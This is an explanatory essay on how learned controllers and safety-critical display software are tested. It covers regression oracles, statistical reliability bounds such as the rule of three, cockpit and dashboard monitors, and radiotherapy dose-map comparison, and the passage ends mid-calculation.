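# Testing learned controllers by their outputs and by their internals

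## What comparing outputs can show, and what it cannot

Engineers who write software for aircraft, cars and medical machines often check it by comparing its output with a result they already trust. They keep a set of inputs, record what an accepted version of the software did with each, and run the same inputs again whenever the code changes. This is called a regression test, and it checks whether behaviour that was acceptable before still is. The method takes little effort and requires no theory of how the software works, which is much of its appeal when the output is a picture or depends on one.

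The results are harder to interpret when part of the system is a learned component, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing as rules. Most learned components today are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose coefficients, called weights, come from training. A reviewer cannot read the weights as she would read a program. A learned component whose output steers a machine or chooses its actions is called a learned controller.

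Suppose a car has a network that turns each camera image into a steering angle. The developers retrain the network on new data. Before releasing it, they run it on 10,000 stored images and compare each new angle with the stored angle for that image, called the reference output. They accept any difference within a tolerance of half a degree. All 10,000 images pass.

The developers now know that the new network agrees with the old one to within half a degree on those 10,000 images. A corrupted weights file or a botched training run would very probably have shown up. But the comparison does not show that the old angles were right. A test oracle is whatever decides if an output is correct, and it can be a reference output, a rule, a person or another program. Here the oracle is the old network, so its errors count as correct. If it steered towards the kerb in image 4,017, the new network would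 pass by doing the same and fail if it steered correctly.

Writing a second program to compute the references independently helps less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs. The versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

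Replay also breaks the closed loop that exists on the road, where the steering angle moves the car and the camera's next image depends on the car's new position. A steering error of 0.4 degrees to the left passes the test on every stored image, but on the road such errors can add up until the car is somewhere that no stored image shows.

### Why "this image is correct" has no formula

For some programs, a correct output is easy to define. A sorted list must contain the original items, each no smaller than the one before it, and a computer can check this for any list. Nobody has an equivalent definition for images. Software treats an image as a grid of brightness values, and the definition would have to pick out, from all possible grids, the ones that show a runway at dusk, or a particular patient's liver without a false shadow. Counting the pixels that differ from a reference image is a poor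 substitute. Shifting a detailed image sideways by one pixel changes most of its values but nothing important, while deleting the minus sign in front of a temperature changes very few values but makes the reading wrong. The same difficulty applies when the image is the input, because engineers usually train a network for a task when they cannot write down its rules.

The properties people can specify are narrower. Grese and Pasareanu define one, local robustness, in *Verification of the learned model*. A network f is locally robust at an image x if f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ less than a small distance δ from x. The paper also describes a version that rules out a specific error. For a classifier that predicts whether a driver will react slowly, moderately or fast, one can try to prove that no input near a given "fast" case is classified as "slow".

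Formal verification means proving that a network's outputs have a stated property for every input in a defined set. There are usually far too many inputs to run them all. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 3 to the power 10,000 variants even if each pixel can only stay the same or move one shade up or down. The verification program has to analyse the whole set at once by working through the network's arithmetic. It needs the weights to do this, so the property can't be proved from outputs alone, even though it concerns only outputs.

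Local robustness guarantees that the network's answer stays the same near x. If the network was wrong at x, a successful proof certifies the wrong answer for the whole neighbourhood. The neighbourhoods are also small, as Grese and Pasareanu point out, although clustering similar inputs beforehand yields larger ones. Years earlier, Littlewood and Strigini raised the more general worry that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. For example, a proof might cover every image within distance δ of a stored photograph, but the same scene in fog may well fall outside that range.

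### Access, choice of inputs, conclusion

Arguments about testing and verification tend to run together three questions that have separate answers.

In output-level testing, the tester sees only the system's outputs for chosen inputs. In internal verification, the tester also uses the code, the weights or the activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes). Formal verification is one kind of internal verification. Other kinds produce an estimate or an explanation rather than a proof.

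The tester may take inputs from a fixed list, draw them at random, or search for ones that make the system fail. An adversarial input is one that a person or a search program has chosen to make the system fail. A search can use the outputs alone, by trying variations and keeping the ones that push the system towards an error, or it can use the weights to calculate which variation to try.

A single wrong output proves that the system has a fault, regardless of who found it or how. It is more useful to distinguish among the cases where testing found no wrong output.

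| Check | Tester uses | Inputs | What follows if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of stored cases | outputs | fixed list | agreement with the references on that list |
| Random sampling from real use | outputs | random draw | a statistical upper bound on the failure rate |
| Adversarial search | outputs, or weights as well | chosen to cause failure | this search, with this effort, found nothing |
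| Formal verification | weights | every input in a stated set | no input in the set violates the property |

Better access to a controller does not by itself lead to a better conclusion. An engineer who has all the weights but only replays the stored list of inputs learns no more than an outsider who replays the same list. A random sample of real inputs can be used to estimate how often the controller fails. Even a clever adversarial search cannot provide that estimate, because nobody knows what share of real inputs the search has covered.

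### The arithmetic of a clean run

Suppose the system fails on a proportion p of the inputs it meets in real use, and a tester draws n inputs independently from that use. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound from a clean run, find the p at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* presents the rule to surgeons as a reminder that a complication can still happen even if it never occurred in a recorded series of operations.

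After 10,000 tests with no wrong outputs, the bound is 3 in 10,000. At ten images a second, a controller processes 36,000 an hour, so this result is compatible with about eleven wrong outputs an hour. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the 95% means software worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that the software has a 95% chance of being better than the bound. That claim would require some belief about the software from before the test.

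If a controller fails on one input in a million, the chance that 10,000 random tests find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. Once released, a controller processing ten images a second would produce a wrong output about once every 28 hours. A tester would need about three million random inputs to have a 95% chance of finding a failure.

Strictly, the developers with 10,000 stored images cannot claim even the figure of 3 in 10,000, because their list is fixed. If they have used it for years, they have also corrected whatever failed on it, so later versions pass partly because they were corrected using the same images.

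### A billion hours and 275 million miles

Safety-critical industries require failure rates far below one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini say the most frequently quoted requirement is the one for civil transport aircraft, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. That requirement excluded software faults, but they considered it unreasonable to exempt software. They did not think the requirement excessive, because at that rate a fleet of a thousand aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

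By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years for a single copy. Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an assessor who starts out ignorant, they derived the chance of surviving a further time t after t₀ hours without failure as t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance is one half when t equals t₀, so a thousand failure-free hours give an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion more requires observing a billion failure-free hours first.

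Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, took a stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, and calculated how long a test would run before the first failure. It would take 1,141,550 years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is too few to tell a good system from a bad one with any confidence, and waiting for three would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

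Butler and Finelli considered whether faster testing could make the method practical. A system that receives one input a day, and that testers can exercise in a tenth of a second, needs only 1.32 years of testing. But flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, and checking whether each answer is correct can take longer than producing it. Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, and a million simulated copies would cut the 1.14 million years to about fourteen months. Test time is therefore no longer the whole obstacle. For a camera-fed network, it is also uncertain whether the network fails on simulated images in the same situations as on real ones.

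Repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not help much either. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the repair history of one experimental program and found that the program would reach their target after 23 repairs, but that the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The faults that cause errors most often appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

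*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, gives the standard calculation for cars. It treats each mile as a test and computes the number of miles a car must drive without a failure as n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where C is the confidence wanted and R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. For that rate, the formula is approximately the rule of three, 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, and gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the rate to within 20%, rather than only bound it, they would need 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are about seventy times more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to bound their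 rate.

Derek Jones, writing on a mailing list for system-safety engineers in December 2025, called the 400-year estimate silly because it assumed only a hundred cars. A hundred thousand cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking what one can know before allowing mass operation. Whether a system already in mass use has turned out to be safe is a different question, and by then the public has already carried the risk.

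Both positions can now be checked against the record of Waymo, the robotaxi company. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. That is enough to be informative about injuries. By the company's own figures, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports a similar 81% from the research institute of the American car insurers, based on a smaller set of miles, but adds that Waymo still lacks the miles to treat fatal crashes separately. Kalra and Paddock's figure also requires that the miles be free of fatal crashes, and Waymo's arguably were not. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, from the Arizona news site Tucson.com, describes a crash in September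 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. Whether that counts as a failure of the controller depends on the test oracle, and the formula has no term for it. Waymo calls the mileage record a retrospective validation and bases its judgement of readiness on other evidence.

### What the bound assumes

All of these figures depend on the tests being independent, the inputs being representative and the software staying the same, and all three are doubtful for a learned controller.

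Independence fails when errors come in bursts, as they do if low sun blinds the camera for ten seconds at a time. Salako and Zhao model this with two numbers, the failure rate x and the probability λ that one failure follows another. The chance of n clean tests becomes

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

With λ = x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. With λ = 1, it reduces to 1 − x, so ten thousand clean tests carry no more information than one. A controller between these extremes might fail on one image in a thousand, in bursts averaging a hundred images. If its failures were independent, it would process 10,000 consecutive images without a failure in about one of every 22,000 attempts. With the bursts, it would do so in about 90% of attempts. At ten images a second, 10,000 images cover less than 17 minutes of driving. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming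 independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". They grant that the assumption can be reasonable where calls on the system are rare and everything effectively resets in between, as with the emergency shutdown of a reactor, but consecutive camera frames are close to the opposite case.

Whether test inputs are representative depends on where they came from. Littlewood and Strigini insist that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that no known method can use a reliability figure from one environment to derive the figure for another. Tests on images that a developer collected in Phoenix therefore bound the failure rate only in Phoenix, and only for the seasons in which the images were collected.

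The number of clean tests, n, applies only to the version that passed them. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that the possible damage from a bad fix has no upper limit. Retraining a network can change every weight, and the new version may fail on cases the old one got right (called negative flips) even if its average performance improves. Strictly, then, each retraining resets n to zero. It is sensible to give the new version some credit for the old one's tests, but this requires an argument that the two are similar in the respects that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity for software.

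Strigini concedes that these assumptions are normally wrong, but defends the calculation as a best case, since a claim of safety that fails even when every mile counts in full certainly fails when some miles do not. He adds that developers never start from ignorance, and that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on the confidence they could justify before it. The 1993 paper gives the example of an assessor who wants a median of a million hours to failure but will test for only a thousand, and who must essentially believe in the million before testing. Statisticians are still working on how to reason cautiously from such beliefs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst-case probability of future failure-free operation across a collection of starting assumptions.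 Evidence from inside the system, where it exists, is a reason for the initial belief, which testing then updates.

The formula does not account for an opponent, because p is the chance that an input drawn from ordinary use causes a failure, and an opponent deliberately chooses inputs that do. Suppose one ordinary image in a trillion produces a wrong output. Random testing will not find these images, and ordinary drivers will almost never meet them. But a person who discovers one can put it in front of the camera, perhaps printed on a sign, and cause a failure whenever it works. The number of clean tests beforehand has no bearing on how often that happens. The defender needs to know how hard such an image is to find, and whether one exists among the images an opponent could produce. Adversarial search gives partial evidence of how hard one is to find. Showing that none exists requires a proof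 over the whole set of images the opponent could produce, and that set must first be defined.

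## Cockpit displays and car dashboards

Most of the software that draws an aircraft's instruments or a car's warning lights contains no learned component. Engineers wrote its rules and can work out what colour each pixel should be for any given altitude and background. Comparing outputs should therefore work better here than almost anywhere else, and in tests on the ground it mostly does. Difficulties arise because display makers cannot get the design records for the graphics chips they buy, and because car designers want warning lights to appear over moving maps and camera pictures.

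### The path of one number

Suppose an aircraft is flying at 2,183 feet. A sensor measures the air pressure, and a program converts the measurement into an altitude. *A Model-based Testing Approach for Cockpit Display Systems of Avionics*, by Iqbal, Sartaj and colleagues, describes the industry standard, ARINC 661, which separates the program that supplies a value from the display system that shows it. The display system receives the altitude and finds the matching graphical element, or widget, in this case a vertical tape of altitudes that slides past a pointer. It calculates how far to slide the tape to bring 2,183 to the pointer and issues drawing commands. Driver software translates the commands for a graphics chip, which computes the colour of every pixel and writes the finished picture to memory. A display controller reads the picture from memory, often 60 times a second, and the panel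 turns the pixel values into light.

Any of these steps can fail while the others work. If the sensor is wrong, the display accurately draws the wrong altitude. A mistake in the tape's scale puts the wrong number at the pointer, and a fault in the chip may smear the digits. If the controller stalls, the screen keeps showing 2,183 while the aircraft descends, with no visible sign of the fault. A check covers only the steps between the source of its reference and the point where it reads the result.

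### Screenshots on a test rig

In the simplest check, done on the ground, testers feed simulated flight data into the display software, save the screen it draws, and compare it pixel by pixel with a previously approved screenshot. With a tolerance of zero, this finds every change, including harmless ones. A new graphics driver version that smooths the edges of letters slightly differently changes thousands of pixels without changing any readings. The testers then have to approve a new set of screenshots, and if they approve hundreds at once, they can accidentally approve a real fault along with the harmless differences.

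Image recognition makes the comparison less brittle. NASA's Johnson Space Center and the University of Texas at Tyler used it on a software mock-up of the Orion spacecraft's three main displays. *Software Verification of Orion Cockpit Displays*, by Biswas, Garcia and colleagues, describes scripts for a commercial tool that operates a screen as a user would. A script contains a small picture of each item to find, searches the screen for it, and clicks on it or logs an error if it finds no match. The demonstration script opens a web browser, types NASA's address, waits five seconds and looks for the agency's logo. Engineers can rerun such scripts after every software change.

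The team's main test concerned the propulsion display, which covers four engines. Each engine has one menu for shutting it down and another for enabling or inhibiting a warning limit. The script opened each menu, chose each option, and recorded the text identifier and number that the display software sent out in response. Although the tool can recognise images, the oracle for this test was a list of exact strings and numbers, which the script compared with the recorded output. The team also used keystrokes to press the simulated buttons around the screen, so the scripts did not depend on finding a picture of each button. Where a precise value is available, checking it is easier and more reliable than checking its picture, but it leaves the drawing untested.

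Biswas and colleagues report that repeated runs returned consistent values, and mention no faults that the scripts found. Repetition is weak evidence. If the software does the same thing each time it gets the same input, testers learn little from running a script again, except about timing faults.

### A specification as the oracle

Iqbal and colleagues replaced the approved screenshots with written rules. They tested an industrial partner's primary flight display, the screen that shows a pilot the aircraft's altitude, airspeed and attitude. They drew a diagram of a flight with 14 states, such as taxiing, climb and cruise, and 33 transitions between them. They then worked with the partner to write 30 rules about what the screen should show in each state, and an aviation expert corrected the rules. For example, the displayed airspeed must be between 10 and 60 knots while the aircraft taxies.

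A program generated 494 routes through the diagram, and the team picked 34 that covered the important states. They flew each route in a simulator with the flight model of a small Cessna and took a screenshot every second. This gave 30,133 images from a little over eight hours of flight. Their software cut the widgets out of each image, using the positions in the display's design file, and read the numbers with Tesseract, a character-recognition program. The software then tested the rules for that phase of flight.

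The rules failed on 4,352 images, about one in seven. Iqbal and colleagues attribute these failures to 18 faults but explain only 16. They added up the counts for separate flight phases, so some faults may be counted twice. Three of the 16 were errors in what the display showed. The airspeed tape ran past its maximum of 200 during descent, two heading indicators showed turns in opposite directions, and the altitude tape stood still for a few seconds after take-off. The other 13 came from functions that the expert had assumed in the rules but nobody had built into the display. A regression test would have missed all 13, because the reference screenshots would have lacked the same functions.

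The rules are loose, however. The one that caught the stationary altitude tape requires only that the altitude be above 0 and no higher than 10,000 feet during take-off. The tape presumably broke this rule because it had stuck at zero. A tape stuck at 500 feet would have passed. None of the rules printed in the paper compares the number on the screen with the one the simulator had just sent, though both were available every second. Such a comparison, with a small tolerance for delay, would test the whole path from the simulator's value to the screenshot.

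Iqbal and colleagues also acknowledge that Tesseract sometimes misreads. Its developers trained it on examples, so this oracle already has a learned component. On a test rig, a misread digit does little harm because it usually raises a false alarm and an engineer can look at the stored screenshot, but nobody has time to do that during a flight or a drive.

### Graphics chips without design records

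Ground tests check the drawing software, but the picture in flight also depends on the graphics chip, and display makers buy chips originally meant for laptops and video games. For hardware designed for aircraft, regulators look for compliance with the standard DO-254 (ED-80 in Europe), which requires documented requirements, reviews and tests at each stage of design. Makers of graphics chips typically do not follow it, and a display maker is unlikely to get equivalent records from them.

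Section 10 of *Development Assurance of Airborne Electronic Hardware* deals with this case. EASA, the European aviation regulator, first issued the document on 11 August 2011 as certification memorandum CM-SWCEH-001. It describes the chips of the time as having 30 to 100 million transistors and several processors running asynchronously. Reverse engineering such a chip may be impractical. A good service record is hard to establish, because a chip may be on the market for only 12 to 18 months and its successor can be too different for the record to apply. The maker may also change the chip without changing its part number.

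Since those options are mostly unavailable, EASA focuses instead on the design of the equipment around the chip. Something independent of the chip should detect any misleading information the chip computes, and either keep it off the screen or flag it as invalid. The strength of the protection has to match the severity of the hazard. A display maker that relies on pilots to notice the problem has to describe the cues they would have and the flight or simulator tests that will check whether they notice it.

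Independence matters because a second copy of the same chip would share its design errors. Blanking the screen stops it from misleading the pilots but also leaves them without that display. If the same chip drives every screen in the cockpit, one design error could blank them all, so EASA also asks that the protection not reduce the overall availability of the displays below what the safety assessment requires.

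EASA is more lenient about functions that the chip's maker never documented. It concedes that proving their absence would be extremely problematic and does not expect complete assurance. It accepts an extensive test programme, including much testing beyond the chip's expected uses, as evidence of a "best effort". Such testing would be weak evidence by itself, because no feasible number of passed tests rules out a one-in-a-billion fault. It is more reasonable when combined with an independent monitor, which limits the damage from faults the tests miss.

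Before EASA's memorandum, the position paper CAST-29 had covered graphics processors in cockpit displays. It was written by the Certification Authorities Software Team, a group of specialists from several aviation authorities. The memorandum includes a comparison of its contents with the team's papers and with orders of the American regulator, the FAA. CAST-29 was probably the model for section 10, since both cover the same subject, but this doesn't show how closely EASA followed it.

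EASA reissued the memorandum as *Development Assurance of Airborne Electronic Hardware* (8 January 2018). It then published newer guidance, developed jointly with the FAA, as *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020). AMC 20-152A is a formally adopted way of showing compliance, so it has higher standing than the memorandum, which is expressly non-binding. It lists graphics processing among the features that make a bought-in device complex, and acknowledges that verifying every configuration of such a device is impractical. Its eight objectives for bought-in devices include checking the maker's list of known errors and including the device's possible failures in the safety assessment of the whole system. For the two most critical levels of hardware, applicants must also show that unused functions cannot interfere with the used ones.

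AMC 20-152A has no passage on misleading pictures, so the requirement to detect and withhold them now has to come from the system's safety assessment. It also doesn't mention CM-SWCEH-001, so it is unclear whether section 10 of that document still has any formal role. A display maker today would start from AMC 20-152A but could still find more concrete advice in section 10.

### A signature for a warning light

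Car makers face a similar problem on a smaller budget. *Digital Cluster and Safety Concept on AM62x*, by Bhargav, Muralidharan and Pande of Texas Instruments, explains how a dashboard works on one of the company's processors. The graphics unit reads stored pictures of dials and needles, scales them, rotates the needles to match the car's speed, and combines them into one image, 60 times a second. The warning lights, which engineers call telltales, need more protection than the rest. They typically fall under level B of the four safety levels in the automotive standard ISO 26262, which allows fewer than 100 dangerous random hardware failures in a billion hours. That limit is about a hundred times looser than the civil aviation requirement for catastrophic failures.

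A monitor can check each warning light on the screen by computing a short number from its pixels and comparing it with a stored value. This takes fewer resources than storing the correct picture and comparing every pixel. One such number is the cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The monitor treats the pixel values in the region around the light as one long string of bits, divides it by a fixed divisor, and keeps the remainder. The division works like ordinary long division, except that subtraction ignores borrowing, so a column gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they agree. The region passes if the remainder equals the one stored for the correct picture.

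The Texas Instruments chip uses a related circuit that reduces a region of the picture to a 32-bit signature. In one of the two designs that Bhargav and colleagues describe, one processor core draws the warning lights and loads the reference signature. A second core, behind a hardware barrier, checks that the first loaded the right reference and compares that reference with the picture's signature. Both cores sit on the same chip as the graphics unit, so they are arguably less separate from it than EASA wants in a cockpit.

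Different pictures can share a signature, although Bhargav and colleagues call it unique. A full-colour region of 52 by 52 pixels contains 64,896 bits, which means that many pictures must share each of the 4.3 billion possible signatures. But the weakness is negligible in practice, because a random corruption has only about a one in 4.3 billion chance of producing the correct signature.

The chip can also compare each frame's signature with those of earlier frames and report a possible freeze if nothing changes over several frames. This catches a stalled controller that a comparison with a correct reference would miss, because a frozen warning light still matches its artwork. However, a parked car's dashboard may be still even when it is working correctly, so an unchanged picture only suggests a freeze unless some part of the watched region always moves.

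All these checks read data before it reaches the panel. Axmann, Langner and colleagues, in *Advanced methods for safe visualization on automotive displays*, extend the check to the light that leaves the screen. They placed eight photodiodes around the edge of a display and built a model that predicts what each one should measure for any picture:

predicted light = sum over all pixels of (weight of the pixel's position × brightness of the pixel).

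They found the position weights by lighting small patches of the screen one at a time, and they measured the brightness of all 16.7 million colour combinations. To remove the effect of daylight, they read the photodiodes during the brief moments when the backlight is off. If a measurement differs from the prediction by more than a set amount, such as 2% of the photodiode's maximum, the monitor reports an error.

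This reliably reveals a dark or badly discoloured panel, but a sum over the whole screen is poorly suited to checking one symbol. A warning light of 52 by 52 pixels covers about 0.13% of a screen of 1,920 by 1,080. Unless it sits close to a photodiode, the change when it disappears could stay well within the 2%. A camera pointed at the screen would do better, and Axmann and colleagues prefer one for remote operators of driverless cars. Inside a car, a camera costs more to fit, and the driver's hand can block its view.

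### When the background changes

A stored signature works only if the region always contains the same pixels. That held when designers placed warning lights on plain black. It fails under alpha blending, in which the graphics unit mixes a symbol with whatever lies behind it:

result = α × symbol + (1 − α) × background,

where α is the opacity of the symbol. Take a red brake light whose pixels have a red value of 230 and a green and a blue value of 20 each, on a scale from 0 to 255, and let α be 0.9. Over black, each pixel becomes (207, 18, 18). Over a grey map with values of 100, it becomes (217, 28, 28). A driver sees a red brake light both times.

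The CRC changes completely. A short example uses only the red value of one pixel, written as eight bits with four zeros appended, and the divisor 10011. A red value of 207 (11001111) leaves the remainder 1011, and 217 (11011001) leaves 0100. A monitor that had stored 1011 would reject a correct warning light as soon as the map appeared behind it.

Widening the tolerance does not help, because two nearly identical pictures can have entirely different remainders. The monitor could compute a new reference for every frame, but it would then have to know the background and repeat the blending, which takes extra hardware or software that somebody also has to trust. It would still reject a light with one wrong pixel that no driver would notice.

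Bürkle, Oboril and Scholl (2024), all at Intel, propose a monitor that measures how unusual a warning light looks in *Learning-Based Error Detection System for Advanced Vehicle Instrument Cluster Rendering*. The monitor takes the finished picture from memory, looks up where the light should be and crops the picture to a small square around that spot. It then passes the crop through the first layer of ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network that others had trained on ordinary photographs. This layer responds to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour. For a crop of 128 by 128 pixels, it outputs 16,384 numbers, called features.

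The next step is principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of data varies most. Bürkle and colleagues applied it to the features of perfectly drawn warning lights on many backgrounds and kept only the main directions. At run time, the monitor projects the features of the current crop onto those directions, reconstructs the full set of features from the projection, and measures the distance between the reconstruction and the original:

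score = ‖reconstructed features − original features‖.

To see why this works, suppose there are two features instead of 16,384, and they are always about equal in good drawings, so the analysis keeps only the diagonal direction. A good light with features (3, 3) is already on the diagonal, so the analysis reconstructs it as (3, 3) and its score is 0. The analysis reconstructs a damaged light with features (3, 1) as the nearest point on the diagonal, (2, 2), which gives a score of √2, or about 1.4. The background can vary without raising the score much if the training images contained similar variation.

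The last step compares the score with a threshold. Bürkle and colleagues set the threshold at 2.1 times the highest score of any perfect drawing in a separate set of images. An active light passes if it scores below this threshold, but a light that should be off fails, because a low score means that it is showing. They also suggest counting only the pixels inside the symbol's outline and averaging the scores over about a second, so that a brief disturbance does not raise an alarm.

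### No misses, no false alarms

The abstract reports that the monitor classified all corrupted test patterns correctly and raised no false alarms. The tests used six warning lights from an open-source dashboard, among them the brake, engine and seat belt symbols. The team added a black edge to the symbols, which makes the monitor's task easier. For each light they prepared these images:

| Set | Images per light | Contents | Purpose |
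|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4,000 | perfect drawings only | fit the principal components |
| Threshold | 1,800 | 200 perfect, 200 of each of eight error types | set the threshold |
| Evaluation | 11,700 | 1,300 perfect, 1,300 of each error type | measure errors |

The error types include a missing light, a wrong colour, random noise, excessive transparency and a partly drawn symbol, each at several strengths where that makes sense.

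None of the 7,800 perfect drawings, 1,300 for each of six lights, caused a false alarm, but by the rule of three the false alarm rate could still be as high as one in 2,600. At 60 frames a second, that would be one about every 43 seconds. Averaging over a second would remove isolated errors, but false alarms are likely to come in runs, because a background that causes one stays on the screen for many frames.

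The claim of no misses depends on how Bürkle and colleagues classified 1,420 images of degraded lights that the monitor passed as good. They called all of them irrelevant because the damage was slight and a person could still recognise the symbol. The paper does not make clear whether the 1,420 images belong to one light or to all six. The monitor passed about 14% of the degraded images if they belong to one light, and about 2% if they belong to all six. Bürkle and colleagues may well be right that these lights were readable, since a slightly transparent brake symbol can still be read. But they made the judgement themselves after seeing which images had passed, and they report no test with drivers.

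### What assures a learned comparator

An engineer can prove from the arithmetic of the division that a CRC detects every single-pixel error. Bürkle and colleagues acknowledge that they can't offer this kind of proof for their monitor. It must score every unreadable brake light above the threshold, but nobody can write "unreadable" as a formula, so the evidence has to come from tests.

The monitor needs less testing than a learned controller would. An unreadable warning light does harm only if the graphics system corrupts it while it is on and the monitor misses the corruption. Suppose the graphics system did this once in 100,000 hours and the target for undetected corruption was once in ten million hours, the level B figure for hardware failures. The monitor would then have to catch 99% of the corruptions. By the rule of three, catching all of about 300 independent corrupted samples would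 support that at 95% confidence, whereas testing a controller directly against the same target would take 30 million hours. However, the samples have to resemble the corruptions that occur in cars. Bürkle and colleagues took their eight error types from earlier publications and generated the images themselves, so their evaluation is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a fault that nobody thought to include.

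They also searched for faulty images that the monitor would accept. A genetic algorithm started with 1,000 faulty images, kept and recombined those with the best scores, and repeated this for up to 10,000 generations, or about ten million images. It found no faulty image that passed the full monitor, and the images that came closest had begun to resemble the real symbol, including its black edge. The search succeeded in fewer than 100 generations against a faster version that used a single feature map. Bürkle and colleagues therefore advise against relying on a single feature map. They recommend the full version for critical lights such as the brake warning, but accept a version that uses only the most relevant feature maps for lights such as the high-beam indicator.

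That search used only the monitor's scores. The paper does not report a search that also used the network's weights, which would have been a more demanding test. This may be acceptable for a dashboard, since graphics chip faults are not designed to evade the monitor. The omission would matter much more for a monitor on a learned controller that reads camera images, because other people can influence those images.

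The proposal uses exact comparison in two other places. While a warning light is off, the monitor can run on a stored test image and compare its map of errors, pixel by pixel, with a stored reference. This is a regression test that runs inside the car. The background in the test image never changes, so any difference points to a fault in the monitor's own computation. Bürkle and colleagues also suggest that when the monitor rejects a light during driving, the dashboard redraw a default symbol elsewhere, on a fixed background, where an ordinary CRC can check it.

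## Radiotherapy dose maps

A test of a dashboard warning light can require an exact match over a fixed background because software produces both images. In radiotherapy, software calculates one dose map and detectors in a radiation beam measure the other. The two never match exactly, so physicists have to decide how much difference to accept.

In intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), a machine aims X-ray beams at a tumour from several directions and shapes each beam with two facing rows of thin metal leaves that slide in and out of it. Planning software sets the leaf positions and calculates the dose each part of the body will receive, in gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation. A good plan gives the tumour a high, even dose that falls off steeply outside it, since the spinal cord may be only millimetres away.

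### From plan to pass rate

Physicists can't fill a patient with detectors, so they measure the dose in a phantom, an object that stands in for the body. *Tolerance limits and methodologies for IMRT measurement-based verification QA* (Miften, Olch and colleagues, 2018), a report for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, describes the usual routine. Once a doctor has approved the plan, the planning software calculates the dose that the plan's leaf movements would deposit in a uniform phantom. A physicist then irradiates the real phantom, with film or a grid of detectors in place, and compares the measured map with the calculated one. If the two maps agree, the hospital infers that the patient will receive the planned dose.

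That inference can fail because a uniform phantom has no lungs or bones, so the comparison does not test how the software handles them. It also cannot show that someone outlined the tumour in the wrong place, or that the patient will lie 5 mm to one side.

Simply subtracting one map from the other gives misleading results near the edge of a tumour. Where the dose falls by 10% per millimetre, placing the film 1 mm off produces a 10% difference at every point, although the treatment may be fine. The gamma index, which Low and colleagues devised, allows for this by also looking for a matching dose nearby. For a point r in one map, it is

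γ(r) = the minimum, over points r′ in the other map, of √[(distance from r to r′ / Δd)² + (dose at r′ − dose at r)² / ΔD²],

where Δd is the distance tolerance and ΔD is the dose tolerance. The point passes if γ is 1 or less. Under a "3%/3 mm" rule, ΔD is 3%, usually of the maximum dose, and Δd is 3 mm. The misplaced film now passes easily, because the right dose is only 1 mm away and γ is at most 1/3. The physicist summarises the map by its pass rate, the percentage of points that pass.

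The allowance for distance can hide large dose errors. On a straight slope where the dose changes by g per cent per millimetre, the largest dose error that still passes is √(ΔD² + (g × Δd)²). Under 3%/3 mm, that is 3% where the dose is flat, but about 30% where it changes by 10% per millimetre. An error of 30% on such a slope amounts to a shift of about 3 mm. Miften and colleagues suggest that a shift of 5 mm or more might be acceptable in muscle, but only 2 mm at the edge of the spinal cord, yet the gamma index applies the same tolerance to both.

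### A missing session

Suppose a plan calls for 35 sessions of 2 Gy each, and the machine delivers 2.9% too little everywhere. At a point in the tumour, the plan says 2 Gy and the detector reads 1.942 Gy. The difference is 0.058 Gy and the tolerance is 3% of 2 Gy, or 0.06 Gy. Comparing the two maps at the same position gives

√(0² + (0.058/0.06)²) ≈ 0.97.

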